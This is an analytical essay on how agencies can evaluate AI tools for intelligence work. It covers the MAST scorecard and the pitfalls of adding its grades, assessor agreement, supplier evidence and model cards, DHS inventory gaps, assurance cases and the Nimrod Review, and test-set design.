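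ICD 203's accuracy standard doesn't require an error rate. Nobody knows whether a forecast is right when an analyst publishes it, so the directive requires the most accurate judgment that the information allows, without avoiding hard questions for fear of being wrong, in wording clear enough for someone to check later. Evaluators of human analysis use ODNI's Rating Scale, an unpublished guide that van Gelder (2019) describes in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, drawing on experience with a research project on reasoning. The scale has grades from 0 to 3 for eight of the standards, but only the labels "unclear," "conditioned" and "unconditioned" for accuracy.

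Engineers can compare many of a machine's answers with known ones before anyone relies on it, so there is less reason to grade only how clearly it states them. Accordingly, under accuracy, the 2019 paper by Blasch and colleagues asked for precision (the share of items a tool flags that are correct), recall (the share of correct items that it finds) and details on how developers handle changes in the data. The 2021 MAST paper went back to the wording used for human analysts, about clear probabilities and unambiguous judgments, and its scorecard graded the item from 0 to 3 like the rest. A high accuracy grade can therefore mean that a tool states its conclusions clearly, whether or not they are correct.

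The ninth standard, visualization, calls for charts, maps or images where they clarify the message. The directive requires them only where appropriate, so a tool that writes short text summaries may need none. An assessor who overlooks this limit will give credit for visuals that add nothing to the message.

These standards were easier to trust as signs of quality when people did all the writing. An analyst who labels the assumptions in a report has probably thought about them, but a language model will add an "Assumptions" heading to any text if its instructions require one. Human reports had this problem too. In *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), some of the people who graded reports with the ODNI scale complained of "box-ticking," and one felt that the scale rewarded "just putting headings and separating information."

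### The grades from 0 to 3

MAST grades a system on each standard as 0 (missing information), 1 (fair), 2 (good) or 3 (meets the standard). The text of the 2021 paper gives no general definition of "fair" or "good." ODNI's 26-page scale for human-written reports describes what each grade requires under each standard, but Marcoci and colleagues found that raters still had trouble telling "fair" from "good."

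An agency therefore has to write its own descriptions. For the summarizer's sourcing, they might look like this:

| Grade | Label | What the assessor must find |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Poor | The summary names no reports |
| 1 | Fair | The summary lists its reports but does not connect them to particular sentences |
| 2 | Good | Every sentence links to a report |
| 3 | Excellent | Every sentence links to a report, with a note on that report's credibility, and a datasheet describes the training data |

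The grades are in a sensible order, but moving from 1 to 2 requires engineering work on the summarizer, while moving from 2 to 3 mostly requires documents. Under this wording, a tool with an excellent datasheet but no links gets at most a 1, which some buyers would consider harsh.

### The published scorecards

The 2021 paper graded three existing tools. Association of Chats to Tracks (ACT) matches what people type in a chat with moving objects in surveillance video. WATCHMAN, a larger platform, searches and combines documents, social media, imagery and other material gathered over several years. The grades and the reasons, in shortened form, are:

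| Standard | ACT | Reason for ACT's grade | WATCHMAN | Reason for WATCHMAN's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 3 | Makes credibility information, relevance and data available | 3 | Does the same, with over 30 sources |
| Uncertainty | 2 | Provides details of the site and clarifies chat terms | 2 | Includes machine uncertainty; people enter their own by hand |
| Distinguishing | 1 | Developers trained it to link keywords with objects, behaviors and events | 3 | Analysts can mark updates to AI results; the AI finds documents but creates no new sources |
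| Analysis of alternatives | 0 | Offers no summary of alternatives | 3 | Provides its top 20 assessments |
| Customer relevance | 2 | Meets a specific user need | 3 | Fits users' needs |
| Logical argumentation | 2 | Matches graphs by associations between words | 3 | Uses high-order Bayesian methods |
| Consistency | 2 | Several case studies verified similarity | 3 | Provides details for near-real-time products, such as preset captions |
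| Accuracy | 3 | Users can verify timing, likelihood and accuracy by eye | 2 | Provides some narratives based on several kinds of intelligence |
| Visualization | 2 | Operators tested it | 3 | Users define their own operating picture |
| Sum of grades | 17 of 27 | | 25 of 27 | |

The original scorecards have no totals, and the last row adds up the grades. Blasch and colleagues call the grades notional. They were fairly close to one of the tools, WATCHMAN, and the 2014 paper they cite for its development has Blasch as first author. They attribute WATCHMAN's good grades to close collaboration between its developers and the intelligence community.

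ACT has a lower total than WATCHMAN but a higher accuracy grade, 3 against 2. The reasons given for the grades don't show that ACT is more accurate or that WATCHMAN is better documented. ACT's 3 is based on users being able to verify its output by eye, not on a count of how often it matched a chat message to the wrong vehicle. WATCHMAN's 2 isn't based on an error rate either. Even if both tools had error rates, the rates would be hard to compare because the tools do different jobs.

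Other grades have similar problems. Under customer relevance, a system designed to meet a specific user need got a 2, while one tailored to user needs got a 3, and a second assessor could not tell the two apart from those descriptions. WATCHMAN got the top grade for logical argumentation because of the kind of mathematics it uses, which doesn't show that an analyst can follow it. It got the top grade for alternatives because it produces a list of 20 assessments, which could be valuable but could also repeat one idea in different words.

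The third tool, the Multi-INT Data Association Tool (MIDAT), brings together situation reports and other intelligence documents to help analysts develop scenarios. Blasch and colleagues describe its grades as mostly "fair," with a poor one for alternatives. They add that a poor grade there might prevent deployment, depending on the context and the user. ACT also got a poor grade for alternatives, but Blasch and colleagues considered its functions sufficient because people monitoring a site in real time have little time to consider options.

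A 0 can therefore mean either that the system has a fault or that it lacks a feature nobody needed. If an assessor marked alternatives as "not applicable" for ACT, its total would rise from 63 percent to 71 percent (17 of 24). A supplier would prefer "not applicable" on every weak item, so the buyer should decide which items apply before the supplier sees the grades.

### What happens when someone adds up the grades

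Managers like a single number, and ODNI's scale for human reports has no guidance on whether to calculate one. Van Gelder expected that someone in the intelligence community would be adding the grades up anyway. Anyone who adds up MAST's grades assumes that all nine items are equally important and that the steps between grades are equal. MAST's grades are ordinal, which means they rank systems without specifying how far apart they are.

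Suppose one summarizer gets a 2 on all nine items, while a second gets six 3s and three 0s. Both total 18. An agency that considers missing information the worst fault might value the four grades at 0, 2, 4 and 5, and the first summarizer would then lead by 36 to 30. An agency that cares most about excellence might use 0, 1, 2 and 5, and the second would lead by 30 to 18. Both sets of values preserve the order of the grades, and MAST provides no basis for choosing between them.

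Comparing totals as percentages is no safer, because the result depends on how the grades are numbered. Salehi and colleagues numbered them from 1 to 4, so their totals run from 9 to 36. ACT's total is 68 percent of WATCHMAN's on the original scale. With the same grades on the 1-to-4 scale, the totals would be 26 and 34, and ACT's would be 76 percent of WATCHMAN's.

WATCHMAN has seven 3s and two 2s, while ACT has only two 3s, so WATCHMAN stays ahead whatever values are given to the scores, as long as higher scores are worth more and the values are the same for every item. Its lead does depend on which items count and how much weight each one gets. If a desk cares only about sourcing, uncertainty and accuracy, ACT wins by 8 to 7. If all nine items count but accuracy gets extra weight, ACT moves ahead only when accuracy has more than nine times the weight of each other item, which is over half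 of the total weight. A buyer who already prefers one of these tools can find weights to justify the choice.

Equal weights are also hard to defend. Van Gelder doubts that visual information can matter as much as sound argument or accurate judgment, and notes that the right weights would change with the situation. Marcoci and colleagues provide some evidence on this point. They calculated how closely the grades on each standard correlated with the grades on the rest. The correlations were between 0.38 and 0.53 for the first six standards, but only 0.19 for accuracy and 0.09 for visualization. In their sample, good grades on the other standards were a poor guide to a report's accuracy grade. For a summarizer, accuracy is the standard on which a failure could get somebody killed, and a total made up mostly of the other standards can hide a weak accuracy grade.

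If each item has a minimum grade, strengths elsewhere can't make up for a serious weakness. If every item needs at least a 1, WATCHMAN passes and ACT fails because of its 0. If accuracy needs a 3, ACT passes and WATCHMAN fails. An agency that applies both rules can buy neither tool. Van Gelder describes a rule of this type, suggested by the risk researcher Mark Burgman, under which an excellent report needs excellent reasoning and at least a "good" on everything else. WATCHMAN meets that rule, but it would fail if the rule required excellent accuracy instead of excellent reasoning.

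Multiplying the grades is another way to penalize a serious weakness, since a single 0 makes the product 0. Van Gelder objects that a report would then score 0 overall for having no charts. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers for the grades. ACT's product is 0 on the original scale and 7,776 on the scale from 1 to 4.

A practical approach is to keep the nine grades separate, give the reason for each, and set targets for the important ones in advance. In *PADTHAI-MM*, a method for designing systems with MAST, the design team judges how relevant each criterion is to the system's purpose and sets a target grade for it before generating any features. The method also includes a target for the overall score, but the individual targets are more useful because an overall score brings back the problems of adding grades together. A buyer who writes down "accuracy 3, sourcing 3,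 visualization 0" before seeing any products will find it harder to change the targets later to suit a favorite.

### When two assessors disagree

All these calculations depend on the grades, and another assessor might have given different ones. Agencies often check this by counting how often two assessors agree, but that count can make the grading look much more consistent than it is.

Suppose two assessors each mark the same 100 items as pass or fail. Both pass 80 items, both fail 5, the first alone passes 8, and the second alone passes 7. They agree on 85 items, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. The first assessor passed 88 items in all and the second passed 87, and two people who pass nearly everything will agree on most items even if they choose which ones to fail at random.

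Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.85. The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is the probability that both assessors would pass an item plus the probability that both would fail it, if each marked items at random but kept their own overall pass rate. Here it is 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13, or about 0.78. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.31 with unrounded figures. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so these assessors achieved less than a third of the possible improvement over chance.

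The assessors agreed on only 5 of the 20 items that at least one of them failed, and the buyer usually most needs to know about the failures. If they had both passed 43 items and both failed 42, with the same 15 disagreements, they would still have agreed 85 percent of the time, but kappa would have been 0.70.

When nearly every item deserves a pass, a few disagreements can make kappa very low, so a scorecard should include all four counts as well as the coefficient. For grades from 0 to 3, unweighted kappa also counts a disagreement between 2 and 3 the same as one between 0 and 3. Weighted versions correct this, but someone has to choose how much worse the larger disagreement is, which again means deciding how far apart the grades are.

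Marcoci and colleagues tested how well people agree when they apply these standards to human work. They gave 15 raters 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems. The raters were humanities postgraduates who had marked essays before, and they first trained for two hours, discussing sample reports until they agreed on how to apply the scale. They used eight of the nine standards, leaving out consistency because there were no earlier reports to compare these with.

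Marcoci and colleagues measured how well raters agreed on each report's total score using the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when scores differ because of the reports and not the raters. It was 0.37 for a single rater, which is poor by the usual convention. It was 0.61 for the average of three raters, just inside the range that counts as good, and 0.90 for the average of all 15. Dropping the visualization standard raised the figure for three raters to 0.76, about as much as doubling the number of raters. The raters were new to intelligence work, and experienced evaluators might agree more often, but real reports would be harder to grade than these.

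Users also disagree about how to score the same AI tool. When 73 airport security officers graded the high-scoring version of Facewise for Salehi and colleagues, their totals had a standard deviation of 5.7 points. If the totals followed a bell curve, about a third of all pairs of officers would have differed by at least 8 points, which is the gap between ACT and WATCHMAN. The officers were users who had tried the tool only briefly, so trained assessors should agree more closely. Still, if different assessors score two products, the difference in totals may reflect the assessors rather than the products.

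ODNI's procedure for grading reports written by people offers a partial remedy. Two raters grade a report and agree on a result, a third checks it, and they write comments to explain each grade. An agency could do the same with MAST, as long as the first two record their grades before they talk. Otherwise the more senior assessor may decide every disputed grade, and the file will not show that the two disagreed.

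Assessors need to agree on a score, but their agreement doesn't show that they measured the right thing. Three assessors who all take "accuracy" to mean clear wording can agree on ACT's score of 3 without counting any errors.

### The defense of MAST

Blasch and colleagues describe the scorecard modestly, as "a first step in the dialog between users, developers, and purchasers," and invite people to test it on their own systems and suggest changes. They expected few tools built for one function to do well on all nine standards. In the later paper on certification, Blasch and colleagues write that scoring a system with MAST gives "a rough qualitative estimate" of its maturity.

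The scorecards work fairly well as a way to start a conversation. MIDAT's poor grade on alternatives gave its users and developers a specific weakness to discuss. A similar grade for the summarizer might lead an analyst to ask why it produces only one account of events. The developer could offer to add a note wherever two reports conflict, and warn that this would slow the tool down. The 2021 paper lists longer development, more complicated screens and slower performance among the likely effects of making a system more transparent. The analyst and developer don't need a total score for this discussion, and a grade they disagree about may be more useful to them than one they accept.

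People monitoring a site and people writing a long-term forecast also have different needs, which supports letting users set the acceptable level. But the same paper recommends the scores as a way to help purchasers compare systems, and a purchaser may never meet the developers. A purchaser who sees that one system scored 3 for accuracy and another scored 2 will probably buy the one with the higher score.

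The user also needs a measure for which they can set an acceptable level. An analyst can decide whether 2 wrong links in 100 is acceptable, but can't decide this from a grade of "good" with no error rate attached. *PADTHAI-MM* handles this better because its design team defines permissible error rates and considers the consequences of failure in a separate step, before setting any MAST targets.

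## Checking the evidence behind each answer

A measured error rate is more useful than a grade of "good," but its reliability depends on how it was measured. If the summarizer's supplier reports 2 wrong links in 100, the figure could come from a careful test, an older version of the tool, or an unsupported sales claim. If an assessor enters it on the scorecard without checking where it came from, the scorecard only repeats the supplier's claim.

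### Five kinds of evidence

The table ranks the kinds of evidence an item can rest on, from weakest to strongest, using the item on wrong links.

| Evidence | What it verifies | How it can be empty or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's word | The supplier is willing to make the claim | There may be nothing behind it |
| A document, such as a summary of test results | Somebody recorded the claim, ideally with a date and a version number | It may describe another version, or repeat the claim at greater length |
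| A repeatable test by the supplier | The tool gets this result on these examples, because the buyer can run the test again | The supplier chose the examples and may have reported only the best of several tests |
| A test by an independent body | The result does not depend on the supplier's choices | The tester may have had no access to classified reports, or may have tested only what the supplier allowed |
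| A record of use | How many errors people found in real work | Nobody records the errors that nobody notices, and next year's reports may be different |

Evidence improves most when a supplier provides a repeatable test instead of a document. A buyer who has the examples, the scoring rules and the version number can rerun the test and discover that a claim is false without the supplier's help. If the supplier provides only a document, the buyer can check only whether it is complete and consistent.

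The ranking holds only when everything else is equal. A supplier's test of the current version can be better evidence than an independent test of last year's version. A supplier's claim is also stronger evidence when the contract makes it a warranty, because a false claim then costs the supplier money. In *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, a study for the Alan Turing Institute, Powell and Oswald (2024) suggest that warranties might sometimes make up for what a supplier keeps secret. They add that incomplete knowledge may not be good enough in national security.

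An assessor can deal with most of this by writing the kind of evidence next to each grade, such as "2, supplier's test, version 4.1, August." A buyer would then see, for example, that seven of a product's nine grades of 3 were based on documents.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Suppliers most often provide documents as evidence. A datasheet describes a data set, including who collected it and how, what it contains and what it is suitable for. A model card describes a trained model, including its purpose, training data, known limits and test results, preferably broken down by the conditions that affect performance. Both formats came out of AI research in 2018 and are now common in industry.

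These documents mainly help an assessor decide what to test. If the summarizer's model card states that the developer tested it only on English reports, analysts who read Arabic reports know the test results do not apply to their work. The section on limits is often the most credible part, because a supplier has little commercial reason to invent a weakness.

Powell and Oswald favor model cards for being short, familiar to developers and easy to compare. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, built a system called Bailo that stores the cards in one place and puts each one through a technical review and a policy review. But a card usually doesn't separate claims from the evidence behind them, and one official told the researchers that people can "just write down an opinion." Suppliers tend to use the card to promote their product. Some software fills in the card automatically, which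 saves time but means nobody has to think about what else the buyer should know.

A model card also covers only the model, while the agency is buying a whole system. The summarizer might consist of a search tool that selects reports, a language model that summarizes them and a filter that removes protected names. If the search tool misses the dissenting report, the summary will omit it, however good the language model is. A system card covers all the parts together, but developers have not agreed on what it should contain. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 was a long, free-form document. Powell and Oswald found that readers of such cards are easily convinced by the evidence included and have trouble noticing what is missing.

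### The Turing Institute's template

Powell and Oswald proposed a system card with six fixed sections for AI that UK national security bodies buy from outside suppliers. They drew on interviews with 28 people from government, industry and academia, and on a workshop with 11 industry representatives. The sections are: a summary, the mission and legal basis, the supply chain, performance and security, ethics, and plans for monitoring and review. The agency completes the section on mission and law without the supplier, and must explain why using the AI system is better than doing the job without AI.

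The supplier's disclosures mostly concern the supply chain and performance. For the summarizer, the supplier would name the organization responsible for each stage of development, with a contact person. It would identify the training data and its origin, the source of the hardware and computing power, and every model in the system, and explain how the parts fit together. It would also provide test results with the reason for choosing each measure, the rate of incidents in live use, and security evidence, such as reports by people who tried to attack the system. Powell and Oswald expect the agency to usually run its own tests too, because a supplier cannot fully reproduce the conditions of use.

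The most contested disclosure is the origin of the training data, which one official called the "biggest issue" with AI from outside suppliers. Agencies worry about poisoned or biased data, but concerns about copyright and intellectual property stop suppliers from being fully open about it. Agencies also want to know who else uses a model, in case another customer is a security risk.

As a proposed remedy, the contract could let a third party carry out audits and spot checks, with the supplier opening its intellectual property to the auditor in a protected setting. It could also require the supplier to keep dated copies of the system so that investigators can examine the version that caused harm. If a supplier still refuses to disclose something, the agency completes the card as far as it can and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

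Powell and Oswald leave open whether a refusal to reveal the source of training data should count as a red flag. A strict rule would exclude most of the leading commercial models, because their developers don't publish full details of that data. An agency that wants one of those models would do better to record that the source is undisclosed and test more heavily for the faults that bad data could cause.

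The template includes a red, amber and green scale for marking areas of concern, but no total score. The people interviewed broadly agreed that assurance is not a way to rank systems numerically. Without a total, the card is less convenient than MAST for a buyer comparing products, but it avoids the problems of adding up grades.

Powell and Oswald wanted agencies and suppliers to begin by trying the template on real systems. The UK government has since included it in an online collection of assurance techniques. The entry, the Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, lists two limitations: the method needs people from several disciplines and considerable organizational capacity, and it depends on suppliers who may be reluctant to share what they know. The entry contains no completed card or description of a trial. Any trials by UK agencies may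 well be secret, so other buyers have to judge the template by its design.

### AI Verify's separation of tests from paperwork

On the Turing card, either a test result or a policy document can support the same answer. AI Verify, a voluntary framework with accompanying software, separates these two kinds of evidence. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched it in 2022. It covers eleven principles, including transparency, security, fairness and human oversight. The software runs technical tests for three of them: fairness, explainability and robustness. The rest of the assessment consists of process checks, in which a company states whether it has taken a particular step and cites a document as proof.

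For a face-matching tool like Facewise, a technical test could measure whether the tool makes more mistakes with older travelers than with younger ones. A process check could establish whether the company has a written procedure for investigating those mistakes. Listing the two results separately lets a buyer see a poor test result even if the company has extensive written procedures. The buyer can also see that most of the eleven principles are assessed only through documents.

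AI Verify has no pass mark. Companies usually run it on their own systems, so its results are suppliers' evidence unless somebody else repeats the tests. The original software worked only with models that sort things into categories or predict numbers, so it couldn't have tested the summarizer. The foundation that now runs AI Verify released a separate toolkit for language models in 2024.

Standard tests like these make products easier to compare, and assessors can examine a few tests more thoroughly. Powell and Oswald accept both points but doubt that one fixed set of tests would suit every use, and they warn that it could turn assurance into box-ticking. They recommend a short list of approved techniques for national security, with guidance on which to choose. That seems a reasonable compromise, provided the agency chooses the techniques before the supplier knows which tests its product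 would pass.

### Who is able to check

An agency needs experts to write a checklist and to review each one that a supplier completes. Suppose a supplier reports that the summarizer's search tool has 95 percent precision. This means that 95 percent of the reports the tool finds are relevant, but it could still miss half of the reports the analyst needs. An official could easily misread the figure as meaning that the tool finds 95 percent of the relevant reports, even though the supplier completed the form truthfully.

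One person Powell and Oswald interviewed said that "the single biggest limiting factor on procuring effective systems is ignorance" in the defense and security sector. Another said that the officials who acquire these technologies lack the necessary qualifications. The United States may not be much better off, given the vacancies in the Pentagon's AI oversight office.

Checking the evidence takes more than technical skill. A lawyer has to judge whether the agency may use the training data, and someone who knows the mission has to judge whether the test resembles the work the system will do. Reviewing each part separately is also not enough, because approved parts can fail when developers combine them.

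The possible solutions all have drawbacks. A board with several kinds of expertise may not have time to review every system, and its members may hesitate to take responsibility for one that none of them fully understands. An agency's own reviewers may be too lenient, which one industry expert called "marking your own homework favourably." Powell and Oswald suggest seconding people from industry as a check, but those people may later return to a supplier. A shared government team would make better use of scarce experts, but each agency would have to wait its turn. Until an agency has a qualified reader for an item, it should leave that item ungraded so that people can tell unchecked answers from checked ones.

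Another option is to use an outside assessor. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype process for this, designed at Carnegie Mellon University. The assessor begins with a table of who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life, then interviews those people using a prepared list of questions. The assessor rates both how the organization built the system and how well the system turned out, using a maturity matrix that sets out good practice for each stage. The final report includes recommendations for improvement.

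The interviews add value to a scorecard because people can contradict documents. For example, a developer of the summarizer might say that the team retests it after every update, while an analyst on the desk might never have heard of one.

Kim and colleagues tried the process on a system that tags business documents at a large private company and on one that helps a government agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They found early evidence that the process was usable in both organizations and could identify problems specific to each system. But the researchers ran both trials themselves, and neither trial involved secrecy or a hostile intelligence service.

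They also do not try to show that a well-run process causes good results, relying instead on the widely accepted view that it helps. A high rating for how a company built the summarizer is therefore evidence that the company took care, but the agency still has to count the wrong links.

Kim and colleagues distinguish assurance from auditing. In their terms, an audit usually examines a system's results after deployment and looks for violations, while assurance also covers the process, continues throughout development and helps the developer improve. Assurance therefore makes the assessor more useful to the developer but possibly less independent, because someone who has spent a year helping to fix the summarizer may find it hard to fail it.

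### What self-reporting leaves out

DHS's public AI inventory shows what can happen when an organization reports on itself. Federal law requires agencies to keep such an inventory and publish it where practicable. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" uses, meaning those whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. These safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment and monitoring for harm.

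One high-impact entry is Mobile Fortify, an app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents have used since May 2025 to compare faces and fingerprints with government records. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), the January 2026 inventory showed that ICE had not finished the app's impact assessment or its monitoring protocols, and had no way for people to appeal. By June, ICE had answered that it had established "sufficient monitoring protocols." EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the entry includes no monitoring results or performance rate. ICE also states that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the models, which Customs and Border Protection (CBP) operates.

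An assessor using a checklist would change the monitoring item from "not met" to "met," but a reader of the inventory would still not know how often the app identifies the wrong person.

*DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 21 October 2026) concluded that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards, and argued that the public cannot use the inventory to assess the risks and effects of particular systems. GAO, however, had found in February that the January inventory contained the required information. The two conclusions are partly compatible, because GAO found that the information was there but did not establish whether the tools were accurate. DHS also changed the inventory after GAO's review.

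Some of those changes removed evidence. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that CBP reclassified an identity app for travelers as not high-impact, gave no reason, and erased the risk information it had entered. ICE moved a license plate reader back to pilot status, though the tool had been operational since September 2025, and deleted every answer about its safeguards. Those answers had all read "in-progress," so the deletion removed little detail, but the inventory no longer shows that the work was unfinished.

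An agency can also avoid difficult questions by classifying a system as lower risk. In January, DHS listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 that OMB's rules presumed to be high-impact but that DHS had decided were not. The 46 included ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from records to help officers find people. DHS's reason was that the addresses are not a principal basis for any decision, but a wrong address could still send armed officers to the wrong house.

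Some systems never appeared in the inventory. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) cites records from a lawsuit showing that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, while the public inventory listed 23. A DHS inspector general's audit found 66 uses that the department had left out of public reporting without a formal justification. Conversely, GAO found in 2024 that one of the two cybersecurity tools in the inventory wasn't AI. DHS reviewed new entries but did not check whether they were correctly described as AI.

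DHS has improved some of its reporting. In its 2024 inventory, DHS left three important questions, including those on harmful effects and appeals, unanswered in 90 percent of cases, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. By mid-2026 it had generally completed the risk sections for high-impact uses. A policy specialist praised the entry for a translation tool because it named the supplier, the risks and the steps taken to reduce them. But the tool had been in use for a year before the inventory gave these details.

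The organization would prevent many of these problems by keeping old answers when it changes them, giving a written reason for each lower classification, attaching a result to every "yes" and marking each waiver. Marking waivers matters at DHS because a new policy lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans on certain uses, according to *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). No rule about the form can reveal a system that nobody entered on it. To find such a system, someone outside the organization has to compare the inventory with contracts and computer records. Similarly, Mackler wants independent audits because DHS currently decides for itself which systems are too sensitive to disclose.

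### From separate answers to an argument

Honest and complete answers can still miss a danger that falls between two items. In a defense example from *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a security team checks a robot for familiar software weaknesses, and a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. The robot passes both reviews, but neither considers that an attacker could make it move dangerously by showing it a misleading image.

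Kapusta and colleagues, most of whom work for the Pentagon's CDAO, instead propose using an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. The top claim is always that the system, used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Developers divide this into smaller claims and decide what evidence each one needs. They test and improve the system until the responsible people accept the case, and they keep monitoring the system in use. Material from existing safety and security reviews can serve as evidence, which avoids repeating tests.

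The paper has no worked example and does not specify what level of risk is acceptable. For the summarizer, one part of a case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Wrong links in the summarizer's output will put no more than 6 unsupported statements a year into finished assessments |
| Argument | This happens only when an analyst copies a sentence with a wrong link and does not notice the error |
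| Evidence on copying | The desk's records show that analysts copy about 1,000 sentences a year |
| Evidence on the tool | An independent test of the current version found 8 wrong links in 500 sentences, or 1.6 percent |
| Evidence on the analysts | In a trial, analysts caught 45 of 60 wrong links that testers had planted, and so missed a quarter |

About 16 of the 1,000 copied sentences would have a wrong link (1,000 × 0.016), and analysts would miss about 4 of those (16 × 0.25), so the claim appears to hold. With a checklist, an assessor could have used much of the same evidence to mark "links tested" and "users trained to check links" as met, without having to consider whether the two safeguards together were sufficient.

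The weakest part of the claim is the estimate of how many errors analysts catch, because the analysts knew they were in a trial and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. If analysts miss half of the wrong links in ordinary work, about 8 unsupported statements a year get through and the claim fails. The agency should therefore spend its next testing money on measuring how well analysts catch errors. The case also doesn't cover omissions, which need a separate claim.

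Powell and Oswald describe assurance cases as potentially complex and burdensome to write, and hard for reviewers to follow. Each case has its own structure, so a buyer cannot easily compare two products. Judging whether an argument is sound is also harder than checking whether a document exists, so assurance cases require the experts that governments lack.

### The Nimrod Review

An assurance case can also become mere paperwork, and the best-known example comes from military aviation. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably ignited on a hot pipe. The Nimrod had a safety case (an assurance case about safety), completed the year before.

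The British government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that it had missed the key dangers. Haddon-Cave considered the safety case the best opportunity to prevent the accident. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified," while giving its customer the impression that the job was done. The defense company QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without properly reading BAE's reports, and the Ministry of Defence's project team accepted the safety case.

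Haddon-Cave traced the failure to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed this treated the safety case as a formality. A record of use is otherwise the strongest kind of evidence, but a long record can include many fuel leaks that, by chance, never reached anything hot.

This is a serious problem for the Pentagon proposal, in which Kapusta and colleagues count a system as "assured" when the relevant people have sufficient confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it. The Nimrod's project team had both. Kapusta and colleagues do require "grounds" for that confidence, but somebody has to read them critically, and nobody did so effectively on the Nimrod.

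A checklist would probably not have done better at finding the fire hazard, because its author would have needed to think of that pipe in advance. But a single item on how many hazards were still open could have stopped the project team from accepting the case. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases, but renaming them "risk cases" and making them short, easy to understand and proportionate to the risk, with as few documents as possible. He also recommended that the people who know and operate the aircraft do more of the work themselves.

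For an AI system, this suggests using a scorecard for whatever an assessor can count or look up, including the number of unresolved problems. The agency would write assurance cases only for the few claims that would do serious harm if they were false. It would also assign one reviewer to try to disprove each claim. With the summarizer, that reviewer could start by planting 60 new errors that are much harder to spot.

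## Choosing the test data and reading the result

The assurance case for the summarizer depended on a count of 8 wrong links in 500 sentences. The testers might have counted 3 if they had drawn the sentences from short, clearly written reports, or 30 if they had drawn them from badly translated ones. The count reflects both the tool and the sentences it was tested on, so an assessor who enters it on a scorecard also has to record which sentences the testers used.

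### Why two products need the same test

Suppose two suppliers each test their own summarizer on their own reports and count the sentences with correct links.

| | Correct on easy reports | Correct on hard reports | Easy reports as a share of the test | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 96% | 70% | 90% | 93.4% |
| Tool B | 98% | 80% | 50% | 89% |

Tool B does better on both kinds of report, but its overall score is lower because its supplier chose a harder test. On a shared test with equal numbers of easy and hard reports, Tool A would score 83 percent and Tool B 89.

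A shared test also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose one tool gets 190 of 200 items right and its rival gets 184. If they took separate tests of equal difficulty, the 95 percent interval for the difference in their true accuracy runs from about −2 to +8 percentage points, so the rival could be the better tool. If they took the same test, the buyer can compare them on just the items that one got right and the other got wrong. Suppose there were ten such items, and the leader got 8 of them right and the rival 2. Two equally good tools would split ten items at least that unevenly about 11 percent of the time. If there were only six such items and the leader got them all right, the chance of so uneven a split would be about 3 percent. The totals are 190 and 184 in both cases, so the buyer should ask for the item-by-item results.

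Blasch and colleagues thought consistent testing might require a standard data set. MAST doesn't come with one, so two MAST accuracy grades are rarely based on the same examples.

### What to record about a test set

A buyer needs to know where the examples came from, who decided the right answers, how hard the examples are and who has already seen them. For the summarizer, the record might look like this:

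| What to record | Example | What the buyer can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 500 sentences drawn at random from the desk's September summaries | Whether the reports resemble the buyer's own |
| Labels | Two readers, with a third for disputes; the two disagreed on 30 sentences | How many of the "errors" are the readers' mistakes |
| Mix | 350 sentences from routine reports and 150 from translated or contradictory ones, scored separately | Whether easy cases raised the score |
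| Exposure | Two named testers and three readers; no supplier staff | Whether the developer could have trained the tool on the answers |

Testers may include more hard cases than the desk normally sees, because a larger sample gives a better estimate of how the tool handles them. The assessor then weights the separate scores for hard and other cases by each type's share of the desk's actual reports. If 10 percent of those reports are hard, Tool B's expected accuracy is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 80, or about 96 percent.

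*AI Data Development* (2025) proposes a scorecard for data sets. It lists the data set's name, owner and version, then summarizes findings in five areas. Under one criterion, a data set earns 1 point if its owner kept the raw data alongside the processed version and loses 1 point if the owner kept only the processed version. This criterion is worth including because nobody can recheck a disputed label without the raw data. In their paper on certification, Blasch and colleagues add that a certificate should come with a model card describing the data the system is expected to encounter, and that assessors should test the system on that type of data.

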